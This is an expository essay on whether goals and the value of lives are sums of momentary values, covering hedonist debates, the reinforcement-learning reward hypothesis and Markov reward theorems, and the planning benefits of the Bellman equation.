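To get amounts of pleasure, Kahneman and colleagues assume that differences in instant utility are meaningful. They add the axiom that raising instant utility by the same constant for the same length of time in two profiles must not change their ranking. Reducing a pain from 9 to 8 for a minute then counts exactly as much as increasing a pleasure from 3 to 4 for a minute. With this axiom, total utility is the integral of instant utility itself, and monotonicity in total utility is no longer needed as a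 separate assumption. Bentham would presumably have accepted the axiom, but a hedonist who thinks relieving agony is more urgent than increasing pleasure would not.

### Doubts about order, dates and slices

Mitrouchev considers separability the most philosophically problematic assumption. In his example, John plays football and then has a beer. He rates the game 6 and the beer 7, for a total of 13. If he has the beer first, he rates it only 5, and he rates the game −3 because he is running around with a full stomach, so the total is 2. Mitrouchev concludes that order affects total utility, and suggests that separability should apply only to episodes far enough apart not to influence each other.

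Kahneman and colleagues had anticipated objections like this. They agree that separability is unreasonable for outcomes: whether a strenuous walk or a book is better in the afternoon depends on whether you spent the morning playing tennis or at a computer. Their axioms are about feelings, and John's two afternoons contain different feelings. The axioms imply that a 6 followed by a 7 is as good as a 7 followed by a 6, but the example does not include that comparison. Kahneman later imagined someone who wins $500 and $10,000 in quick succession and then suddenly dies. The smaller prize is more enjoyable if it comes first. But if all we know is that the person had a mild pleasure and an intense one, Kahneman saw no compelling reason to care which came first. (Those who think a life should improve as it goes on do see one.)

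The football case does suggest a different worry, that some feelings may depend so closely on earlier ones that nobody could have the same feelings in the opposite order. It is hard to imagine feeling relief at good news before feeling the anxiety of waiting for it. The theorem still requires a ranking of every profile, including those that no one could live through, and our intuitions about such profiles are weak evidence for or against the axioms.

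Mitrouchev also questions whether all times must count equally. A man might rate his morning at work −2 and his evening at home with his cat 7, and give the evening extra weight. If he does this because he enjoys the evening more, he counts the difference twice, since the ratings already include it. The man disagrees with the theory only if he would give an evening more weight than an equally pleasant morning. Mitrouchev notes that the philosopher Derek Parfit would ask the man for a reason, but wonders whether people always need one.

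Moments can be added up only if each has a single value. Kahneman thought the brain continuously evaluates how things are going, and that summarizing this in one number is a tolerable oversimplification. Mitrouchev doubts that one number can capture the pleasure of eating chocolate while sad. A patient who rates only pain during a medical procedure may also feel fear, hope or curiosity, and the area under the pain curve would then miss part of the experience.

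Even with perfect measurements, it isn't clear that we can evaluate one slice of a life separately from the rest. Suppose a doctor wants to know which of two procedures is better for a patient. Adding up the pain during each procedure answers this only if the choice makes no difference to how the patient feels at other times. But the patient may dread the next appointment, or avoid it and become ill. We can extend the slice to include these effects, as Kahneman and colleagues do when they count the slide shows as part of the safari. But it is hard to know where to stop, because most experiences go on affecting people through memory and habit. Perhaps few slices, or none, would add the same amount of pleasure to any life in which they occurred.

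Edgeworth avoided this difficulty by integrating from the present into the endless future. The sum can then still be correct for whole lives, although it helps the doctor little. Kahneman and colleagues claimed only that experienced utility is the right standard in some cases, and they treated identifying those cases as a separate value judgment.

Kahneman eventually lost confidence in the programme. In a 2018 interview quoted by Mitrouchev, he said he had become convinced that people want to be satisfied with the story they tell about their lives, and care less about how they feel from moment to moment. That is a reason to doubt that people want only pleasure, but it doesn't affect how someone who does want only pleasure should add it up.

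### Hedonists who do not add

Epicurus was a hedonist, but he thought that the greatest pleasure is freedom from bodily pain and mental distress, and that death is nothing to us. Bentham's sum makes this view of death hard to accept, because if more pleasant time always improves a life, a death that prevents it makes the life worse than it would have been. Voorhoeve (2018), in *Epicurus on Pleasure, a Complete Life, and Death*, adds that people who believed in the sum would naturally long for more time and worry about losing it, which would make tranquillity impossible.

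*Life and Death* (Binmore 2015) uses the methods of economics to defend some of Epicurus's views against the utilitarian approach. *The Pleasures of Tranquillity* (Voorhoeve 2022) reconstructs the argument that duration is irrelevant. Binmore divides experience into episodes so finely that a person in an episode cannot tell its parts apart by how they feel. If a conversation in a garden begins to drag and you start to want a game of croquet, a new episode has begun. Binmore claims that a person in the middle of an episode is indifferent to how long it lasts by the clock. If what is good for a person follows the person's own preferences in this respect, an episode's length does not affect the value of a life.

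Binmore's rule is that only the best and worst experiences in a life count, and it leaves their relative weight open. A short argument for it starts from the irrelevance of duration. Take a life with three episodes, at levels 0, 5 and 10. Raising the 5 to 10 cannot make the life worse, and it produces a life with a 0 and a longer 10. Since duration is irrelevant, that is as good as a life with just a 0 and a 10. Lowering the 5 to 0 cannot make the life better, and the result, a longer 0 and a 10, is also as good as a 0 and a 10. The original life is therefore no better and no worse than a life without its middle episode. If order doesn't matter either, the same argument lets us remove every middling episode from any life.

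The argument uses monotonicity in instant utility, so Binmore's hedonist can accept that axiom, but the other two axioms fail for this hedonist. If someone's worst moment is mildly pleasant, adding a neutral moment gives them a new worst moment and can lower the value of the life. Improving an ordinary year makes no difference when the life already contains something better and something worse.

In a 2020 book, Binmore proposed a rule that ranks lives first by their worst experience, on the grounds that Epicurus put avoiding pain above seeking pleasure. Under this rule, a life spent entirely at −7 on a scale of pleasure and pain is better than a happy life with one minute at −8.

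The weakest step is the claim about indifference. Someone absorbed in an unchanging experience may have no view about its length, but they could still have a preference when choosing beforehand between a minute and an hour of it. Nor does their indifference during the episode show that their good should follow the preference they have at that time. Kahneman and colleagues report that people agree duration matters once their attention is drawn to it, even though it has little effect on how they remember unpleasant episodes.

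Voorhoeve rejects Binmore's rule but also thinks Epicurus was right not to add up the moments of a life. On the Epicurean view he proposes, the best life is one in which a person becomes tranquil and stays so until death. A painful breakup with a passionate but unreliable lover may be worth going through to reach that state, even if it is the worst experience of one's life. This counts against ranking lives by their worst episode, though Voorhoeve notes that a rule that also gives weight to the best episode could favor the breakup too.

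His reason for ignoring the duration of tranquillity differs from Binmore's. Tranquil people want to spend any further time they have in tranquillity, but they don't want to stay alive to have more of it. Voorhoeve adds the premise that something can be bad for a thoughtful, informed adult only if it frustrates one of their desires. On this premise, tranquil people lose nothing by dying that would have made their lives better. Someone who thinks pleasure is good for people whether or not they want it will reject the premise, and can still hold that a longer tranquil life is better.

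Voorhoeve's view is also not purely hedonistic. He thinks pleasures are more valuable when people achieve them through reasoning and wise choices, so two lives that feel exactly the same can differ in value. Binmore's rule, not Voorhoeve's view, therefore tests whether hedonism implies that a life's value is the sum of its moments' values. Under that rule, a life's value depends only on how its moments feel, as hedonism requires, but it is not a sum.

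Hedonists who think a life is worth the sum of its moments need a further premise about how pleasures combine. The natural one is that an extra hour of pleasure always improves a life by the same amount, whatever else the life contains. This doesn't follow from pleasure being good in itself, which means only that its goodness doesn't derive from anything else, such as its effects. Epicurus believed that all pleasure is good in itself, but he denied that a complete life gets better by going on longer.

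## The computer scientists' case that goals are sums of rewards

Computer scientists use the discounted sum to give a goal to a program that has none, whereas economists use it to describe the preferences people already have.

### Reinforcement learning and the reward hypothesis

In reinforcement learning, a program interacts with an environment step by step. At each step it is in some state and takes an action, then receives a number, the reward, and moves to a new state. A cleaning robot might get 1 for each piece of litter it picks up and −50 for falling down the stairs. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and the program learns by trial and error to follow policies with a higher expected total reward. The standard model is the Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The reward also depends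 only on these, which makes it a Markov reward. The value of a policy is the expected value of

R(s₀, a₀) + γ·R(s₁, a₁) + γ²·R(s₂, a₂) + …

Here a₀ is the first action, a₁ is the second, and so on, and γ is a fixed discount factor. The formula is the same as in the reduction claim, with R in place of u and γ in place of δ, except that a reward can depend on the action as well as the state.

Richard Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes "can be well thought of" as maximizing the expected sum of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives. Bowling and colleagues explain why the hypothesis matters by combining it with John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". If Sutton and McCarthy are both right, a program that could maximize any sum of rewards could achieve any goal,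 so solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence. It might also be necessary, since any system that could achieve every goal would have to maximize expected reward at least implicitly.

There are also practical reasons to use Markov rewards. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, point out that psychologists, biologists and economists already use numbers for the immediate worth of a state of affairs, such as the cost of buying a solar panel. Rewards that depend on the whole past are much harder to learn. If there are ten combinations of state and action, a Markov reward function consists of ten numbers, but a reward function over ten-step histories can consist of ten billion.

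On one reading, the hypothesis is true but not very interesting. Suppose the goal is to follow a particular policy that picks one action in each state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) observe in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that a reward of 1 for that action and −1 for any other makes the policy optimal. But a designer can write down these rewards only after working out what to do in every state. Bowling and colleagues object that the agent would then need intelligence for little except carrying out the policy.

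The more interesting reading is about preferences, which a designer can have without knowing how to satisfy them. The question is whether, for any ranking of histories and lotteries over histories, there is a Markov reward function whose expected sum produces the same ranking. Three papers have answered this by adding conditions to those of von Neumann and Morgenstern.

### Why one discount factor is not enough

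Pitis's *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that must walk along the side of a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, staying on the middle path 0, and staying on the high path 50. The agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up, and four routes that include jumps also have assigned utilities. If we assume a discount factor of 0.9 and choose rewards that fit the high path and these four routes, the low path gets a utility of −30 and the middle path −20. Both numbers are wrong, and they rank the middle path above the low path when it should be below. Pitis reports that the same happens with any other fixed discount factor below 1.

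A simpler example with different numbers shows how this kind of conflict arises. Suppose that for an agent on the middle path, staying there forever has a utility of 0, jumping down at once has a utility of 80, and jumping after one more step has a utility of 72. Waiting one step reduces the advantage of jumping over staying from 80 to 72, so a step on the middle path multiplies later differences by 0.9. On the high path, suppose that staying forever has a utility of 50, jumping at once has a utility of 0, and jumping after one more step has a utility of 10. Here waiting one step reduces the difference between staying and jumping from 50 to 40, a factor of 0.8, so no single discount factor fits both paths.

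Are such preferences irrational? Pitis proposes seven axioms for rational planning, and the preferences in the cliff example satisfy them. The axioms apply to prospects, where a prospect is a starting state together with a policy to follow from there. The first four are essentially von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The other three are:

- Irrelevance of unrealizable actions: the agent is indifferent between policies that differ only in situations that will never arise.
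- Dynamic consistency: the agent ranks policies for the future in the same way just before taking an action and just after, when it does not yet know which state the action will lead to.
- Horizon continuity: following one policy for a long time and then switching to another is almost as good, or as bad, as never switching.

The argument depends mainly on dynamic consistency. The agent has one utility function for policies before it acts and another for the same policies after it acts. Dynamic consistency requires both to rank all lotteries the same way, so by the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem they can differ only in their zero and unit. The utility before the action is therefore a constant plus a positive multiple of the expected utility after it. The constant is the reward for the action, and the multiple acts as the discount factor. The argument doesn't require the multiple to be the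 same for every state and action, so the cliff walker can discount by 0.9 on one path and 0.8 on another.

A fixed discount factor can still be enough for an agent that acts optimally. Pitis proves that if an optimal policy exists, then for any fixed γ below 1, some rewards make that policy optimal and give it the right utility. The reward for an action is the utility of taking it and acting optimally afterwards, minus γ times the expected utility of acting optimally from the next state.

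However, these rewards can rank suboptimal policies wrongly, so an agent that can only choose between two such policies might pick the worse one. Agents often fail to find the optimal policy, and Pitis suggests that some preferences may be too complex for any intelligent agent to satisfy fully.

### Memorylessness and additivity

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reach a similar result more simply, using lotteries over finite histories. They add one axiom, memorylessness, to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four. Under this axiom, if two lotteries over the future start from the same state, adding the same past to both does not change their ranking.

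The proof is almost the same as before. Adding the same step to the start of every future doesn't change the ranking of lotteries over those futures, so it can only change the zero and unit of their utilities. Each step therefore has two numbers, a reward and a positive multiplier for everything that follows.

Suppose a traveller takes either a scenic road or a plain road to a town and then has either a good dinner or a modest one. The scenic road has a reward of 2 and a multiplier of 0.1, perhaps because it is so tiring that little afterwards matters. The plain road has a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 1. The good dinner has a utility of 10 and the modest one 5. The traveller prefers the scenic road by itself, and prefers the good dinner after either road, but still prefers the plain road with the modest dinner (1 + 1·5 = 6) to the scenic road with the good dinner (2 + 0.1·10 = 3).

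A plain sum rules this out, so it needs a stronger axiom, which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call additivity. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the traveller makes the journey (heads) or stays at home (tails). Before the toss, the traveller must choose between a better dinner on heads and a present worth 2 on tails. If the journey is by the plain road, the better dinner adds 5, so the traveller prefers it to the present. If the journey is by the scenic road, the better dinner adds only 0.5, so the traveller prefers the present. Additivity forbids this reversal. When both options share the same past on one side of the toss, replacing that past with another must not change which option the agent prefers. If the agent's preferences satisfy additivity, every multiplier can be 1, and the utility of a history is the undiscounted sum of its rewards.

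The sum has no discount factor, but a risk that the process will stop can have the same effect. If there is a 10 per cent chance of stopping after each step, the next reward has only a 90 per cent chance of arriving, and the one after that 81 per cent.

These theorems also apply where Debreu's does not. Debreu assumed that any state at one time could be combined with any state at another, but in reinforcement learning many sequences are impossible because each state must be reachable from the one before. Debreu also needed states to vary continuously, whereas these theorems get their continuous scale from probabilities, so they cover the world with only a good and a bad state.

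Under a still stronger axiom, the path between the first and last states doesn't matter, so the utility of a history is the value of its last state minus the value of its first. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh think this suits chess and freestyle swimming, but not gymnastics, where it matters how the athlete performs the routine.

### The Markov reward theorem

Bowling and colleagues use a single axiom that covers both discounted and undiscounted sums. Let t be a step, which for them consists of an observation and an action, and let h and k be two histories that could follow it. Consider two coins:

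- The first gives t and then h on heads, and k on tails.
- The second gives t and then k on heads, and h on tails.

Both coins give an equal chance of h and k, and the same chance of t. They differ only in which history the agent has to wait for. In the simplest case of the axiom, where the multiplier is 1, the agent must be indifferent between the coins, even if it much prefers h to k.

An agent that discounts would not be indifferent, because it would rather delay the worse history. The general axiom compensates for this by biasing both coins. If the multiplier for t is γ(t), heads has probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) and tails has probability γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)). With a multiplier of 0.5, heads comes up two times in three. The axiom requires each step t to have a multiplier between 0 and 1 that makes the agent indifferent between the biased coins, whatever h and k are.

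The reward formula follows in two lines. Since the coins have equal expected utility, multiplying both sides by 1 + γ(t) gives

u(t then h) + γ(t)·u(k) = u(t then k) + γ(t)·u(h)

Now let k be the empty history, in which nothing happens, and set its utility to 0. If we write r(t) for the utility of t on its own, this becomes

u(t then h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

This is the Markov reward theorem. An agent's preferences satisfy the five axioms if and only if there are rewards and multipliers for which this equation holds and expected utility represents the preferences. For a history of three steps, the equation gives

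r(t₁) + γ(t₁)·r(t₂) + γ(t₁)·γ(t₂)·r(t₃)

If every step has the same multiplier δ, this is the discounted sum. The axiom allows the multiplier to vary between steps, so the discounted sum is only a special case.

Allowing the discount multipliers to vary makes a large difference. Take the author who wants at least one reader in each of the next thousand years. Suppose every year has a reward of 0, with a multiplier of 1 if someone reads the book that year and 0 if nobody does, and the end of the thousandth year brings a reward of 1. A history then has a utility of 1 if the book has a reader every year and 0 otherwise, which matches what the author wants. With constant discounting and the same description of the years, going unread in a given year always lowers the utility by the same amount, whether or not the book has readers in all the other years.

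When multipliers vary, one number per state is also no longer enough. Suppose one first step has a reward of 2 and a multiplier of 0.5, and another has a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 0.9. If the rest of the history has a utility of 0, the first step is better, by 2 to 1. If the rest has a utility of 10, the second is better, by 10 to 7. The ranking of steps can therefore depend on what comes after them, which even Koopmans's recursive form does not allow. As a result, the theorem supports the reduction claim less than it might seem to.

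Bowling and colleagues handle endless futures by comparing what two policies lead to over longer and longer finite periods. One policy is at least as good as another if its results are at least as good over every period beyond some length. This lets them use undiscounted rewards, whereas Koopmans needed a discount factor below 1. However, some policies become incomparable, because if two policies keep overtaking each other forever, neither is at least as good as the other.

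An economist had found nearly the same formula forty years earlier. Epstein (1983), in *Stationary Cardinal Utility and Optimal Growth under Uncertainty*, considered lotteries over endless streams of consumption. He assumed that today's consumption does not affect how a person ranks lotteries over the future, and that delaying two lotteries by a period does not change their ranking. Together these amount to memorylessness. With a continuous utility function and at least one strict preference, they lead to

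U(c, y) = v(c) + B(c)·U(y)

Here c is consumption now, y is everything after it, v(c) corresponds to the reward, and B(c) is the multiplier. An example is Epstein and Hynes's function, in which better-off people are more impatient.

Epstein's multipliers are always below 1. If one were above 1, repeatedly adding the same consumption to the start of two different streams would make the difference between their utilities grow without limit, but his assumptions keep utilities bounded. Pitis thinks this argument is too demanding for agents in general, because it requires them to evaluate impossible sequences, such as a chess game in which a player makes the same opening move forever. Pitis therefore allows a multiplier above 1 for some steps, as long as there is discounting in the long run.

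To get a constant multiplier, Epstein had to add the assumption that later consumption does not affect how a person ranks lotteries over the first two periods. This is extended independence applied to lotteries. Memorylessness alone is not enough, because it only stops the past from influencing choices about the future.

### A goal that no sum of rewards captures

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who wants a learning agent, Bob, to perform a task. They let Alice define the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of histories of a fixed length. For each type of definition, they prove that some tasks in some environments have no suitable Markov reward.

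In their most instructive example, Bob has the same two actions available in each of two states, and Alice wants him to choose a different action in each. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that Bob visits the first state, then the second, and then stops, and that the actions are turning left and turning right. Left-right and right-left are acceptable, but left-left and right-right are not. Let p(L) and p(R) be the rewards for turning left and right in the first state, and let q(L) and q(R) be the rewards in the second, after any discounting. The two acceptable policies together have a total of

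[p(L) + q(R)] + [p(R) + q(L)]

The two unacceptable policies together have a total of

[p(L) + q(L)] + [p(R) + q(R)]

These are the same four numbers in a different order, so the totals are equal. But if each acceptable policy were better than each unacceptable one, the total for the acceptable policies would have to be larger. For example, if Alice gives both acceptable policies a value of 10, the values of the unacceptable ones must add up to 20, so at least one of them is 10 or more.

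Varying the multiplier doesn't help. If Bob has turned left, turning right next must have the higher reward, and if he has turned right, turning left must have it. A multiplier can shrink the difference between q(L) and q(R), but it can't reverse it. Bowling and colleagues accordingly find that Alice's preferences violate their fifth axiom. (They also note that a richer description of the state can resolve the problem.)

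The goal of always moving in the same direction across a grid causes a similar problem. Bob may go only north or only east, but not mix the two, and rewards for separate moves cannot depend on whether they match his earlier ones.

Another of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples is less troubling. Alice accepts one policy and rejects another, although the two differ only in a state that Bob never reaches. No reward can separate the policies, but they lead to the same history, so her preference between them is not about histories. Pitis's axiom about unrealizable actions rules out such a preference.

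To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, in small environments that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and such sets were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from each other. The counterexamples are therefore not rare among possible tasks, but the experiment is weaker evidence about the tasks people actually want done, which are not random sets of policies. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for any task in a known, finite environment, or determines that none exists.

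### Several objectives, and what could have happened

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, look for limits among goals people might plausibly have. They require a reward to rank all policies correctly, not just pick the best one, because a program in a complex environment, such as a robotics problem, will probably not find the best policy. Pitis gives much the same reason for this requirement.

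They first consider agents with several objectives, each with its own reward. Suppose we score an automated taxi on safety and punctuality and judge a policy by the lower of its two expected scores. One policy scores 10 for safety and 0 for punctuality, and another scores 0 for safety and 10 for punctuality. A policy that tosses a coin at the start to decide which to follow has an expected score of 5 on each, so it is better than both. With a single reward, however, the coin-tossing policy's expected total is the average of the other two policies' expected totals, so it cannot exceed both.

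Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several objectives only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of them. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes putting safety first and using punctuality only to break ties. It also excludes maximizing punctuality subject to a minimum level of safety.

Such goals are poor evidence for holism, though. In the taxi example, both original policies have a lowest score of 0, so we are indifferent between them, yet we prefer a coin toss between them to either one. This violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition, so even a utility function over whole histories could not represent the ranking. Bowling and colleagues similarly show that maximizing one reward subject to a constraint on another can violate both independence and continuity. A defender of the reward hypothesis can call these goals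 incoherent. Someone who thinks they are reasonable has a quarrel with expected utility, whether or not value adds up over time. (Skalse and Abate also show that Markov rewards cannot express the standard forms of risk aversion about the total reward, which is a separate problem.)

Skalse and Abate's most unusual examples are what they call modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do. Suppose we want a robot always to be able to return to its starting point. It need not actually return, so we can't tell from a record of where it went whether it succeeded. In any one environment, a designer could list the states from which return is possible and write an ordinary reward. But no single reward works in every environment, because the robot may be able to return from a state in one environment but not from the same state in another. Skalse and Abate argue that listing the states by hand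 defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let a program learn in an environment its designer does not fully understand.

Modal tasks, which depend on what an agent could have done as well as what it did, raise a problem for the whole framework of preferences over histories. Two robots can go through the same states and actions even though only one of them could have turned back. If we care about that difference, either histories must include facts about what was possible, or we care about more than histories. If the states include whether the robot can turn back, an ordinary reward can penalize losing that ability, so this example does not show that value fails to add up over time.

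Skalse and Abate point out that programs can still learn many of these tasks. Researchers have designed special algorithms for tasks with several objectives, for risk-sensitive tasks and for some modal tasks. A machine may therefore be able to pursue a goal that no Markov reward expresses.

### What "settled" means

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling and colleagues, shows when a goal can be expressed as a sum of rewards. On their interpretation of Sutton's hypothesis, a goal is equivalent to maximizing a sum of Markov rewards, with multipliers that may vary, if and only if the preferences behind it satisfy five axioms. They say explicitly that they neither proved nor refuted the hypothesis. No theorem of this kind can establish whether people's goals satisfy the axioms.

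Even the first four axioms are open to doubt. Completeness requires an agent to compare every pair of lotteries, but someone may have no view about how to weigh justice against mercy, which is different from being indifferent between them. Psychologists have also found that people's choices often violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goals are distinct from their behavior in pursuing them. This is a fair answer if the violations are mistakes that people would correct on reflection. But the person who wants to turn left once and right once has made no mistake, and that goal still violates the fifth axiom unless the state includes a record of the first turn.

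## What becomes simpler if the claim holds

The discounted-sum formula makes preferences over histories much easier to write down, measure and act on, so even someone who doubts that every goal fits it may want to use it. Each of these benefits depends on a different part of the claim, so some remain when only part of the claim is true.

### Writing preferences down

In a world with ten states, a utility function over histories of ten periods could need ten billion numbers, one for each history. A reward function that depends on the whole past could need as many. If the value of a history is the sum of the values of its states, and those values can vary by period, we need only 100 numbers. If the values are the same in every period except for a constant discount factor, we need only ten numbers and the discount factor.

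Here the sum accounts for most of the reduction, and constancy only reduces 100 numbers to eleven. Constancy matters more for longer histories. Over a thousand periods, a sum with a separate function for each time needs 10,000 numbers, and over an endless future it needs infinitely many, but the formula still needs eleven. Memorylessness without additivity falls in between, at up to 200 numbers, because it requires a reward and a multiplier for each transition, and ten states have up to 100 transitions.

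*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes a similar point about desires in general. If an agent cares about whether each of ten independent propositions is true, a database of the agent's utilities might need 1,024 entries. If the utilities are additive, 20 entries are enough, one for the truth and one for the falsity of each proposition.

Nobody can store ten billion separate utilities, so people's preferences must have some short description, but that doesn't show that they are additive. For example, the timeless book's author wants at least one reader in every year, which is short to describe but is not a sum over years.

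### Measuring preferences

With fewer numbers to measure, we also need to ask the agent fewer questions. Let B be the best of the ten states and W the worst, with u(B) = 1 and u(W) = 0. To measure another state s, we use the history that starts with s and then stays at W. We compare it to a lottery that starts with B with probability p and with W otherwise, and then stays at W. We ask the agent which p makes the two equally good. The periods at W add nothing, so u(s) = p. Eight such questions cover the remaining states.

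A ninth question gives the discount factor. The history with B in the second period and W in all others has a utility of δ. If the agent finds it as good as a lottery with a 90 per cent chance of B in the first period and W afterwards, and a 10 per cent chance of W throughout, then δ = 0.9. Nine answers therefore determine how the agent ranks every lottery over ten billion histories. Without the formula, we would need a question about every history except the two that set the zero and the unit, which would take about 317 years at one question per second.

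Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that additivity also lets us infer preferences in one situation from preferences in another. If a journey to town has utility 1, and the journey followed by dinner has utility 6, then dinner has utility 5. We can use this number for someone who is already in town, without asking about histories that start there.

These methods assume that the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of the sum. *Measuring Discounting without Measuring Utility* (Attema, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2016) avoids this assumption by comparing payments over different stretches of time. Suppose someone is indifferent between an extra $10 a week in weeks 1 to 30 and the same payment in weeks 31 to 65. Under the sum, the value each option adds is the utility of the extra $10 times the total weight of the weeks in which it arrives. The two stretches must therefore have the same total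 weight, whatever the money is worth to the person.

In their experiment, 97 students divided a year into parts of equal weight. On average, the first 24.5 weeks counted for as much as the remaining 27.5. In four more questions, the students divided the halves into quarters and then the first and last quarters into eighths. The researchers used the answers to estimate a weight for each of the 52 weeks. A conventional method, which needed seven questions about dated payments and 20 about lotteries, gave similar results. Both methods implied a discount rate of about 35 per cent a year. If the researchers had also assumed a constant discount factor, they could have estimated all the weights from the first question alone.

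The method depends on separability, which the researchers tested. They asked the students to find the week that divides the middle half of the year's weight into equal parts. If separability holds, the same week divides the whole year's weight in half. The two weeks matched exactly for 54 of the 97 students and were at most one week apart for 80, but the differences were systematic enough for a statistical test to reject separability. A second test did not reject it. Separability therefore seems to be a good approximation for small weekly payments over a year. But people can save money and spend it later, so we should expect stronger links between periods when the options are meals or holidays.

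*A Direct Method for Measuring Discounting and QALYs More Easily and Reliably* (Attema, Bleichrodt and Wakker, 2012) had introduced a method of this kind for medical decisions. It measures discounting first and then quality of life, again without using risk.

### Planning one step at a time

The largest benefit is in planning. If we take the first state out of the formula, what remains is δ times another sum of the same form:

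U(s₀, s₁, s₂, …) = u(s₀) + δ·[u(s₁) + δ·u(s₂) + …] = u(s₀) + δ·U(s₁, s₂, …)

Let V(s) be the highest expected total that an agent can get when it starts in state s. After its first action, the agent arrives in some new state s′, and from there it can get V(s′) at best. Since a higher total from then on always makes the whole history better, the agent never has a reason to settle for less. To find the best first action, it therefore only needs to compare the immediate results of each action and the values of the states that the action might lead to:

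V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + δ·Σ P(s′ | s, a)·V(s′)]

In this equation, called the Bellman equation, R(s, a) is the utility of the current period, which may depend on the action a, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to s′.

Suppose a working machine yields 10 per period and never breaks down, while a broken one yields 0. A repair takes one period, in which the machine yields −5, and the discount factor is 0.9. (If we want each number to depend only on the state, we can treat "under repair" as a third state.) For the working machine, the equation is

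V(working) = 10 + 0.9·V(working)

so V(working) = 100. Repairing a broken machine is worth −5 + 0.9·100 = 85. Leaving it for one period and then repairing it is worth 0 + 0.9·85 = 76.5, and never repairing it is worth 0. The owner should repair it at once.

Chance adds little difficulty. If a working machine has a 10 per cent chance of breaking down before each new period, we get two equations with two unknowns:

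V(working) = 10 + 0.9·[0.9·V(working) + 0.1·V(broken)]

V(broken) = −5 + 0.9·V(working)

The solutions are about 87.6 and 73.9. Waiting a period before the repair would be worth only 66.5, so the owner should still repair the machine at once.

Now suppose the owner ignores the structure of the sum and lists every plan for the next 30 periods. If a plan says only, for each period, whether to repair the machine if it is broken, there are 2³⁰ plans, or about 1.07 billion. If the decision can also depend on which earlier periods the machine worked in, a plan needs an instruction for each of more than a billion possible records, and the number of plans has over 300 million digits.

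With the Bellman equation, the owner can work backwards from the last period, making one comparison per period, or 30 in all. In the last period a repair is pointless, because no time remains to benefit from it. In the period before, a repair is worth −5 + 0.9·10 = 4, so it is better than doing nothing. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, write the equation for a fixed number of periods this way, with a separate value for each state at each time. In an endless future the time left is always the same, so the best action depends on the state, not the date.

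### Why the past drops out

Suppose the owner has paid for six repairs and is deciding whether to pay for a seventh. The total for the whole history is the sum so far plus δᵗ times the total from now on, where t is the number of periods that have passed. The sum so far is the same whatever the owner does next, and δᵗ multiplies the future total of every option equally, so neither affects which option is better.

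This argument also needs an assumption about the world, namely that the current state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next. If a machine that has been repaired six times breaks down more often than one that has never been repaired, the state must include the number of repairs, even if the owner doesn't care about that number for its own sake. Becker and Boyd describe the same pattern in economics. Someone who reconsiders a spending plan halfway through needs to know what assets they have left, but not how they spent money earlier.

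An agent can sometimes ignore its past even if its preferences are not additive. With only von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, it may have to consult its entire past before each action. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that memorylessness removes this need in a world of the kind just described, as long as every policy has a well-defined value. Additivity also lets the agent improve each part of a history separately. If preferences are additive and two people plan different legs of a journey that meet in the same place, each can choose the best version of their own leg without asking about the other. The traveller on the tiring scenic road could not divide the planning this way, because the road that is better by itself makes a good dinner afterwards worth much less.

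### Counting the time in each state

Under the formula, we can also work out what a policy is worth from how much time it leads to in each state. Let d(s) be the discounted time in state s, which means the probability of being in s now, plus δ times the probability of being there next period, plus δ² times the probability for the period after that, and so on. Grouping the terms of the expected sum by state gives

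value of the policy = Σ u(s)·d(s)

With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted times spent in each state over an endless future always add up to 10. If the machine never breaks down again after a repair and the owner repairs it at once, the discounted times are 1 under repair and 9 working, so the value is −5·1 + 10·9 = 85, as before. If the owner waits one period first, the discounted times are 1 broken, 0.9 under repair and 8.1 working, so the value is −5·0.9 + 10·8.1 = 76.5.

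Once we know these times, we can recalculate the policy's value without planning again. If the price of the machine's output falls and a working period yields only 2, repairing the machine immediately is worth −5 + 18 = 13. Immediate repair remains better than leaving the machine broken as long as a working period yields more than 5/9.

Because the value is linear in the time spent in each state, a robot can't do better by splitting its time evenly between two rooms than by spending it all in the better one, just as tossing a coin between two policies couldn't be better than both for the taxi with a single reward. Researchers in convex reinforcement learning study goals that depend nonlinearly on these times, as Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues explain in *Submodular Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

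### What survives when the assumptions are weaker

The Bellman equation works because a better continuation always makes the whole history better. Koopmans's recursive form can have this property without being a sum, so we can replace the addition in the equation with another aggregator. One reason to do so is that the additive formula makes a person's willingness to shift consumption between periods the reciprocal of their aversion to risk, as *On the Bellman equation in recursive stochastic dynamic programming* (2026) points out.

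When the future is uncertain, it matters at what point we average over possible outcomes. Bäuerle, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2020), in *Stochastic dynamic programming with non-linear discounting*, replace multiplication by δ with a more general discount function. Earlier work with such functions averaged the utilities of whole histories, which made the planning problem change with the date. They average inside the recursion instead, and show that the Bellman equation has a solution and that some optimal policy is the same at every date. Such results do not automatically extend to other recursive utilities. *Dynamic Programming with Recursive Preferences* (2018) notes that one existing method of proof does not appear to cover many of the forms economists use.

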